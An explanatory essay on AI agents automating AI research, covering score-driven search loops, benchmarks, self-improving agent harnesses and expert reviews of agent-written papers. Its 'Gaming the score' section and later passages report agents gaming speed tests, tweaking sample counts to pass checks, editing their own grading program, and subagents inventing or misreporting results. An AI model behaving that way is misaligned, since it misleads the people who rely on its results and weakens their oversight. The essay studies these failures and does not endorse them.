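Between its large jumps, AI has advanced mostly because people changed one thing in a training recipe, measured the effect and kept whatever helped. AI agents can now do this for days at a time with little or no help. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most recent studies of automated AI research use tasks of this kind, in which the agent tries to improve its score on a fixed metric. How much improvement the agent finds depends largely on the resources each trial takes and on how much earlier researchers have already found.

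### Propose, run, score, keep

The agent starts with a working program, such as the training code for a small language model, and a fixed budget. It then repeats four steps until the budget runs out.

1. Propose: the agent reads the best program so far and the results of earlier trials, and writes a changed version.
2. Run: a computer executes the changed version.
3. Score: a separate program grades the result, for example by measuring how long the training took.
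4. Keep: if the grade beats the previous best, the changed version becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent drops it.

The agent doesn't need to know why a change works, and most of its ideas can be bad. If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent trial has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 trials have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A researcher whose ideas work one time in five has about the same chance with 14 trials.

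Suppose the researcher spends a day thinking of each idea, at a cost of 1,200 dollars, while the agent's ideas cost almost nothing. The total cost then depends on the price of a trial.

| Price of one trial | Agent, 300 trials | Researcher, 14 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 3,000 dollars | about 17,000 dollars |
| 1 million dollars | 300 million dollars | about 14 million dollars |

Making many poor guesses costs the same as making a few good ones when each trial costs about 59 dollars. Below that price the poor guesses are cheaper, and far above it the researcher's judgement saves a lot of money.

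Some trials in AI research cost far more than others. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, expects improvements to post-training or to how fast a finished model runs to be cheap to check. But a developer may not learn how well a new pretraining method works on a leading model until it has spent millions of dollars on training.

The calculation also makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the success rate stays at 1 per cent, but an agent gradually uses up the improvements it can think of. The second is that the score is always right, but a noisy test will also pass some useless changes.

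Karpathy's autoresearch experiment of March 2026 is about the simplest working example of the loop. In each trial the agent changes the training code, trains a small model for five minutes on one chip and measures how well it predicts text. Fortune reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of just under 3 per cent. When Karpathy applied the same changes to a larger, though still small, model, it trained 11 per cent faster.

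A chart from the project, reproduced on the website Garry's List, shows some of the changes the agent kept. The agent halved the amount of text the model reads between corrections, added a short warm-up at the start of training, and doubled one of the learning rates, which set the size of the corrections. Any experienced engineer would recognise these adjustments, and learned skill and patience seem enough to find them.

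The observed success rate can also fall to zero. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared Karpathy's single agent with a group of agents that formed three teams, for network design, training schedule and optimizer (the rule for correcting a network's settings). The teams kept seven changes from 93 experiments, and the single agent kept none from 100. Pursuing several directions at once may well help. But an agent with a true success rate of 1 per cent would fail all 100 trials 37 per cent of the time, so one run without a success is weak evidence.

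### Fresh code and heavily optimised code

Agents make their largest gains on code that nobody has optimised yet. Anthropic gives its models a plain program that trains a small language model on a CPU and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. Clark lists the average results.

| Model | Date | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
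| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

By Anthropic's estimate, a human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Scores on other engineering benchmarks have also risen quickly. In CORE-Bench, an agent must install the code of a published paper, run it and answer questions about the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The best score rose from 16.9 per cent in October 2024 to 64.4 per cent in February 2026.

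Agents do less well when they compete with work that experts have already refined. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small language model that has only been pretrained, and must train it further to do well on a given test, such as school mathematics or programming. The benchmark combines four models and seven tests. As of April 2026, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, while the versions that the models' developers had tuned scored 51 per cent. The agents had a narrower goal, since they could aim at one test while the developers wanted a model that was good at many things, but the agents also had a fixed and fairly short time to work.

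The best-documented example of polished code is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. With help from an AI model, METR sorted the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Since speed-ups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only a further factor of about 1.5.

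That seems to strongly support Clark's picture of AI research, but the contest's history also gives some support to Chollet's. Contestants borrowed most of the early improvements from published papers and software libraries. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, so originality became more important as the easy gains ran out. The early invention was the optimizer Muon, which developers have since used to train large models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, a benefit that the contest's timing doesn't measure.

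Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rates none of the four ideas as deep. One of these agents noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had overlooked for months. However, most of the recent records set by people use ideas that are no deeper, and METR considers four cases too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. It is also unknown how closely people directed these agents, or how many attempts failed first.

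An agent's speed-up can look impressive simply because the agent started from an old version of the code. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a search that used test results to guide new proposals cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human contestants had already achieved much shorter times.

### How long the loop keeps paying

In a July 2026 study, METR tried to measure when an agent stops being worth its cost. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific speedrun contestants, whose answers implied that each 1 per cent of extra speed takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly 2,500 dollars at 150 dollars an hour.

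METR then spent more than 10,000 dollars running six agents from record 78, when training took about 85 seconds. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to 3,000 dollars. By definition, an agent with a 3,000-dollar horizon had achieved about a 1.2 per cent improvement after spending that much, and a person would have been the better investment for larger budgets. This improvement is tiny compared with the 52-fold gain on Anthropic's task, probably mainly because hundreds of hours of human work had already gone into the speedrun code, though the models and tasks also differ.

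The apparent progress of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was only noise. When METR retested their final programs, it found no gain over the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 per cent of their changes.

An agent that beats a person with 1,000 dollars doesn't do so again with the next 1,000. METR explains this with an analogy to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks them quickly and then has nothing left to pick, while a person works more slowly but can reach higher. A second agent of the same kind finds the same branches bare. The 300-trial calculation fails for the same reason, since trial 301 is less likely to succeed than trial 1. METR's figures are rough, partly because the agents wasted a lot of computing time and partly because METR based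 the cost of human work on only two interviews. It also tested agents only on their own, and a person working with an agent might do much better than either alone.

### Ten thousand runs without a new method

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for automated research, spent far more on the same contest. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, one based on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7. They competed in a track where contestants try to reach the target accuracy in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 hours of chip time. At three dollars an hour, the average run would cost about four dollars, which is cheap enough to test guesses.

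Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. But both agents relied heavily on other people's entries. The main method in Claude's best recipe came from a contestant's public submission, which Claude found only because it checked the site again after staff restarted Claude. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to restart an agent, enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it was stuck on. In one stage, when staff required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

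Some of their mistakes were also poor research practice. They did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, so they may have rejected methods that would have worked. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the staff had Claude remove unnecessary parts, its result improved by about 20 steps.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, repeated the exercise with 18 models and no internet access. It covers 153 runs, some as long as eight days. Every run started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result humans had claimed by then was 2,600 steps.

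| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8 per cent |

Two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, so the order of models with similar results means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

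Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models found the same winning ideas but ran their experiments differently. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after one disappointing run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, removed parts that no longer helped, and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Once Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

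This evidence is mixed for the general-learner argument. Judging when to repeat a test or return to an old idea is part of research taste, and newer models are clearly better at it, at least when their results are scored. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and every winning ingredient resembled something in the literature. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or a result of the contest's design. The contest fixes the network and the data, which leaves little room for a new paradigm.

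Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology that had a less favourable result. Agents with about 2.7 days on similar hardware recovered less than 10 per cent of what people had achieved in five months. The two tests used different models and rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Improving the agent itself

The loop's results can also be used to train the model, which improves later searches. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes a set of 5,758 machine-learning tasks that a program can grade, most of which the researchers generated automatically. They trained a fairly small language model on its own and other models' graded attempts. With the search procedure unchanged, training raised the model's medal rate on a short version of MLE-Bench from 39 to 61 per cent. An improved search procedure brought it to 71 per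 cent, above GPT-5.5 with its own standard tools. On a separate benchmark, NatureBench Lite, training raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result from 50 to 70 per cent.

This is an example of Cotton-Barratt's knowledge loop in AI engineering. If practice raises the success rate per trial from 1 to 2 per cent, the agent needs about 150 trials instead of 300 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

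The system AIDE2, which the company Weco AI presents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, works on the agent's own code. An AI research agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that decides which solution to work on next, what to remember and how to check results. AIDE2 leaves the model alone and runs the loop on the harness:

1. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one.
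2. The rewritten agent works on a set of AI engineering tasks with a fixed budget for each.
3. A program grades its solutions on data that the rewritten agent never saw.
4. If the average grade beats the previous best, the rewritten agent becomes the new starting point.

In eight days, AIDE2 produced 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent continued to develop several kinds of solution instead of always refining the best one so far, and it read short summaries of earlier attempts instead of the full history. It matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set.

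Every agent had the same budget, so the gain is in efficiency, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a higher score alone would be. But the underlying model learned nothing, and every task could be scored automatically.

A better research agent isn't necessarily better at improving research agents. Weco tested this by comparing an agent from the middle of the run with the human-built agent in the outer role. Each drove three runs of 50 rewrites from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got near its final grade after about 20 rewrites instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Weco calls the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive. AIDE2 therefore improved at research tasks, but it is still unknown whether it got better at improving research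 agents, which an accelerating loop would require.

### Gaming the score

An agent that searches hard for a higher score will sometimes get one without doing the intended task. Weco tested for this with GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip. Each agent tried to make kernels faster and could see their speed when they ran alone. Weco then ran the kernels in real training programs to check whether they were still faster. In 55 per cent of 38 cases, the original agent's kernels showed a gain in the isolated test that did not carry over, compared with 32 per cent for the final AIDE2 agent and 39 per cent for the human-built agent.

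The fall is encouraging because nothing in the loop rewarded honesty on this task. It may be a side effect of grading each rewritten agent on hidden data, which favours agents whose solutions generalise. Still, if a research agent games about a third of its results, someone else has to do a lot of checking.

AIDE2 also changed part of its own grading. One task's scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. Weco points out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair may account for some of the rise in its grade, and an agent that can alter its scoring program could also alter it to cheat.

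In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some models used a milder trick, adjusting the number of samples until a result passed the statistical test. The company therefore wrote a checking program that the agents could not change. For each claimed record, the program repeats the training eight times with fixed random seeds and requires an improvement that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. With these rules in place, an AI monitor that audited the runs every hour found no cheating.

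Even under stricter rules, an honest agent that keeps whatever scores best will slowly fit its solutions to the particular test it uses. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined this with agents that chose training data, designed rewards and set the order of practice problems. The study selected each solution by its score on one test, then tried it on others that the agents had never seen. For choosing mathematics data, the agents' best selection averaged 65.6 per cent on the unseen tests, compared with 59.7 for a random selection. For designing rewards, one version raised the score on the selection test from 49.0 to 52.4 per cent and improved on one unseen test, but fell from 46.8 to 42.0 on another. Across the tasks, later gains on the selection test didn't always carry over to the unseen tests.

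This matters because better data accounted for much of the recent progress in pretraining. The study suggests that agents can do some of the work of improving data. However, random selection is an easy baseline to beat, and a laboratory would need a steady supply of fresh tests.

### From small models to large ones

The low-compute trials above all use small models, but laboratories want to improve large ones. Some gains carry over well. For example, a faster kernel for an operation in the large model's training program directly saves time there, so the small test is nearly the same as the real job.

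In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system keeps a varied population of good programs to build on. In one case, it made the kernel for an operation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by about 1 per cent. The overall gain was much smaller because the operation is only one part of training, but 1 per cent of such a training run is still worth a great deal of money.

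It is harder to predict whether changes to how a model learns will still help at larger scale. METR counts Muon, like the transformer, among the methods whose advantage grows with scale. But a trick that suits only the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model probably won't help one a thousand times larger. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from the speedrun would work in real training.

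In safety research at Anthropic, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an automated weak-to-strong researcher, a group of agents that look for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A program can score each method by measuring how well the strong model performs after training. According to Clark, an Anthropic researcher gave each agent a direction to explore, and the agents beat the company's own baseline. The work was small in scale, and the methods did not yet carry over to a production model.

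Searching with small models can still shorten the list of ideas that a laboratory has to test on larger models, though it will miss the ones that work only at scale.

### What scored search has found in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether this kind of search can find anything new, because a program can often check the answer exactly. The check has no random noise, and a correct result stays correct at any scale.

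One of the clearest examples is AlphaEvolve, which can discover new results by proposing solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 needed by a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. The saving grows with the size of the grid, because one can split a large grid into four-by-four blocks, split each block again, and apply the method at every level. Grids about a million numbers wide have ten levels, so the number of multiplications is multiplied by (48/49)¹⁰, a reduction of about 19 per cent. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it improved on the best known answer in about a fifth of them.

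These problems suit the loop because the score has many levels, so an answer with 60 multiplications helps the loop find one with 55. Proofs are harder to search for because the checking software only accepts or rejects them, so a proof with one missing step gets the same score as nonsense.

Hubert and colleagues' system dealt with this by creating easier practice problems. For a very hard problem, it generated millions of variants, attempted them all and trained on its successes until it could solve the original. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed days of computation, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. This is a very inefficient way to learn by Chollet's measure, but the checker can grade each extra attempt with little computation.

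The Olympiad problems already had solutions. In an attempt on about 700 of Erdős's questions that were listed as open, mathematicians had to judge the answers themselves. Most of the 13 successes repeated solutions that were already in the literature but that the list had missed. A proof checker would have accepted these too, because it can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is new or worth knowing.

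Since then, AI systems have produced many more new proofs, including the hundreds of manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the general-learner argument, which says that a system can do nothing useful once its training data runs out. But mathematicians had usually stated the problem precisely before the search began, and a failed proof attempt costs far less than a failed attempt at a new way of training a large model.

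## What AI agents achieve on open-ended research questions

A program can check a proof, but people have to judge open-ended research because no program can tell whether a study has answered a question worth asking. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers at academic conferences. Kirgis and colleagues instead asked scientists who had already spent months on the same questions to judge the agents' work.

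### AI-written papers in peer review

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the text. One paper scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings, which usually have a higher bar than a workshop. The paper presented an automatic method for getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Humans helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers.

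These successes are evidence against the claim that agents can't do open-ended research at all. But acceptance is a noisy measure of quality, as Kirgis and colleagues explain. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, gave the same submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Submissions have since grown so fast that many reviewers are inexperienced or work in a different area from the papers they review. NeurIPS doesn't expect even expert reviewers to check every line.

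Because peer review is noisy, submitting more papers raises the chance that at least one is accepted. If each paper has a 10 per cent chance, ten submissions have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one acceptance. Generating another paper is cheap, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances. Sakana AI is publicly known to have submitted three papers, but people chose which three. According to the contributor list of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper from the same team, several members read many AI-generated papers to decide which to submit. Picking the best of many drafts takes research taste, so the accepted paper partly reflects the team's taste.

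*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a case with less room for luck, because its team submitted only one paper. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a main talk. The accepted paper extends a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to correct a network's settings. However, the team used the AI system as a tool, checked its results thoroughly and edited the manuscript. The acceptance is therefore better evidence for the kind of partnership that Weston and Foerster recommend than for what an agent can do alone.

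### Giving agents a question that experts have worked on

Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders know the question far better than an ordinary reviewer would. Many forecasters expect AI to speed up research in a similar way, with scientists handing over whole projects and judging the results.

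The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, which they call Personas, studies whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. The agent had to find a way to change a trait, show whether the traits were independent, and test whether they affected a behaviour it hadn't trained.

The other paper concerns TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they have seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes in the data. The design also had to use something peculiar to this type of model.

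Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, its own virtual computer and full web access. The agents could check their remaining time and money and hand work to subagents, which are separate instances of the model. They could also use several AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

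The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The team stepped in three times during the runs. It repaired a fault in the harness, gave the agents an extra day (included in the six) because their drafts were still below their own reviewer's standard, and asked them to rewrite the papers because the prose was almost unreadable.

### Two rejections

The authors rejected both papers.

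| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa of AISI, who reviewed the Personas paper, found its methodological choices "bizarre". The agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a good reason for choosing them. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list, after training the model on text full of such words, so the measure may have been circular. The paper also reported that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method when both had the same capacity, which left little reason to use the paper's method.

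The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent proposed a general-purpose alarm instead. The alarm beat two published methods on artificial data, where it scored 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but it scored only 0.60 on real data. Nguyen thought it was essentially an existing method.

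Some of the work was good. Both reviewers praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved practical problems. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The Personas agent also made a minor finding that interested its reviewer. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

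The team found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better grade, whereas gaming often occurs on scored tasks. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that an author would give at least a weak accept. Of the eleven who predicted specific problems, nine expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. So even people who correctly expected the agents to fail underestimated the agents' engineering.

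### The five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues studied the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing, but small tests often miss real effects. If a true hypothesis passes a small test only 30 per cent of the time, an agent that gives up after one failed test will discard 70 per cent of its true hypotheses. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so they discarded those first.

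The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The reviewer of the Personas paper still objected at the end that the agent had picked its traits by hand. Africa noted in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

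Neither agent went back to the beginning when its approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all in the first 14 hours, with over 100 hours left. Then it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it was supposed to build was impossible. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

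The agents managed time and money badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model credits unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its reviewer. The team suspects that models have picked up a human sense of how long things take, even though an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

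Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one credit for the best AI reviewing tool available, but only one used it.

The team then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Whenever the agent stopped early, a second instance reviewed its draft and the harness sent the agent back to work. The run reproduced nearly all the earlier failures. This time the agent also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so little remained to test the best one properly. However, it improved on the earlier runs by finding and using a real dataset whose contents had shifted, while Opus had relied mostly on artificial shifts.

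### Which failures better training could fix

Poor budgeting and forgotten instructions look like habits that training could change. A program can check whether an agent kept to a page limit or a spending plan, so a developer could give a model a lot of graded practice at both. The two models also misjudged their budgets in opposite directions, which suggests poor calibration more than an inability to learn.

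*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) shows what such practice might look like. It turns 100 published papers into 310 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a paper with a figure removed and has to recreate the figure by running the experiments. An AI judge then grades the result against criteria written for that task. This practice could teach an agent to plan its time and run a proper experiment, but it is less likely to teach it when to abandon an approach, because the agent knows that somebody has already made the experiment work.

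Judging what counts as enough evidence is a less clear case. The AI reviewers listed most of the serious faults but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. If a reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, a developer can use its verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so their AI reviewers may reject everything.

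Some evidence suggests that models can learn this kind of judgement. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a fairly small model trained on the ratings beat the leading models by up to 27 per cent and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers. The result may not carry over to AI research, because the scientists rated ideas rather than finished studies, and the ratings came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

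The failures to backtrack and to find creative repairs are the best evidence of weak fluid intelligence. The agents did well at the start, when knowledge of earlier papers was enough to suggest sensible hypotheses, but badly once they had to respond to their own unexpected results, which were not in any training data. The general-learner argument predicts this pattern. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve.

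However, the same pattern could have other causes. The team's members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their first interpretation. If they were locked in, an instance that had not worked on the failed approach might choose better. The reviewing subagents had not worked on it and saw that the work was weak, but their job was to criticise the paper, so nobody learned whether they could have designed a better study. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed them towards a negative result.

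In trial runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers. A high reasoning setting improved both the reading and the writing, which is a sign of fluid intelligence on Cotton-Barratt's definition, but the five failures remained. Chollet's definition, which concerns learning from new experience, seems closer to what the agents lacked.

### How much two papers can show

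Two failures don't rule out occasional success. An agent that could answer one such question in five would still fail both 64 per cent of the time. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol used one of the same questions, so it is better evidence of whether the failures depend on the model than of how many questions agents can answer.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Evans found that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own, and Africa's review includes a passing complaint that the agent's work "misses the point of our paper". This bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' first hypotheses were close to the original authors' own, and the main objections were to poorly chosen data and unsupported conclusions, which an outsider can check. The AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never accepted them either,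 though its reviews were milder.

The harness may have worsened the agents' results. A fault in OpenClaw crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost part of its working memory after each crash. The run with more crashes got the lower score, but both agents failed in much the same ways, as did the agent that ran in Codex. The harness may also be hard to improve. When the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw's set-up using the logs of the trial runs, the model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them solved the main problems.

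The original researchers had months to work on their questions and used far more computing power than the agents. The team doubts that extra time would have changed the result, since the Opus agents left much of their budgets unused. The team couldn't use Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Some core members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They acknowledge that this may have influenced the design and their reading of the logs, and they have published the reviews so others can disagree.

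Other studies involve different compromises. *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed et al., 2026) had specialised AI systems write full papers on questions from the natural sciences, which domain experts compared with published originals. The experts had less reason to favour the originals because they hadn't written them, but the systems could already have been exposed to the published findings. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), ten scientists set 15 unsolved problems that follow on from existing papers, and the researchers turned each scientist's standard for a publishable answer into a checklist. The checklists make agents easier to compare but could miss good answers that the scientists hadn't foreseen.

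### Newer models and larger trials

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave recent frontier models a problem with a measurable result but no set method. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. That technique came from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. So agents can fall well short even with a score to guide them, when a high score requires a new idea. This is an early result based on a single technique.

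The largest trial so far gave agents much more freedom. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks on a shared server. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. This is a modest form of backtracking, since withdrawing a claim is easier than finding a better approach.

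Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar preprints by people. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the judges' average scores out of 10 in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
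| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. Their high scores for rigour contrast with the shadow evaluations, where weak experiments were a main complaint. The judges may explain part of the difference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a popular AI reviewing tool, on its own. That tool was also the most lenient in the shadow evaluations, and both agents gave its praise too much weight. The gap in novelty is small, and AI judges may be particularly bad at assessing novelty.

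In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent chose its own question. AI reviewers rated the five resulting papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. People had set the research area in one or two sentences, and the kind of research changed with those sentences, so even a little human direction mattered a great deal.

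A Hugging Face project is the best counterexample to the idea that agents can't question the premises of their work. Staff gave an agent 11,000 hours of chip time to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the overall score from 58.8 to 62.8 per cent, beating a mixture that the staff had found after more than 200,000 hours. It also doubted some of the team's earlier findings, ran experiments to challenge them and found flaws in the benchmarks. Because the agent had a score to improve, acting on a correct doubt could raise that score immediately. A TabPFN agent that questioned its own approach would have had no such immediate feedback.

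### Whether faster AI progress needs open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues accept that their results may not settle how much AI can speed up AI research. Companies may not need agents that can handle open-ended questions on their own, or the skills the study measured may not be what limits progress. They also don't know how much of the work on leading models is open-ended and how much is improving a known score.

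*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts that progress will be rapid on things that are easy to verify, such as making existing systems cheaper and faster, but that this won't lead to explosive growth. The essay presents this as a judgement and describes plans to watch what happens. It also notes that Anthropic counts Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement, which suggests that at least one leading company thinks the ability to do open-ended work matters.

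Shorter tasks are a better guide to how companies use agents now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. A researcher who delegates such tasks sees a result the same day and can change direction.

This kind of supervision might have saved the shadow projects. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses and could run the experiments, and the TabPFN agent went wrong within its first day. Someone who read its notes that evening could have told it to test its ideas on better data before giving up on them. If half an hour of advice a day were enough, a researcher would spend three hours on a six-day project and could supervise many at once. The shadow evaluations can't show whether such advice would have been enough, because the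 agents had to make every research decision themselves.

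## Whether tests of fluid intelligence predict research ability

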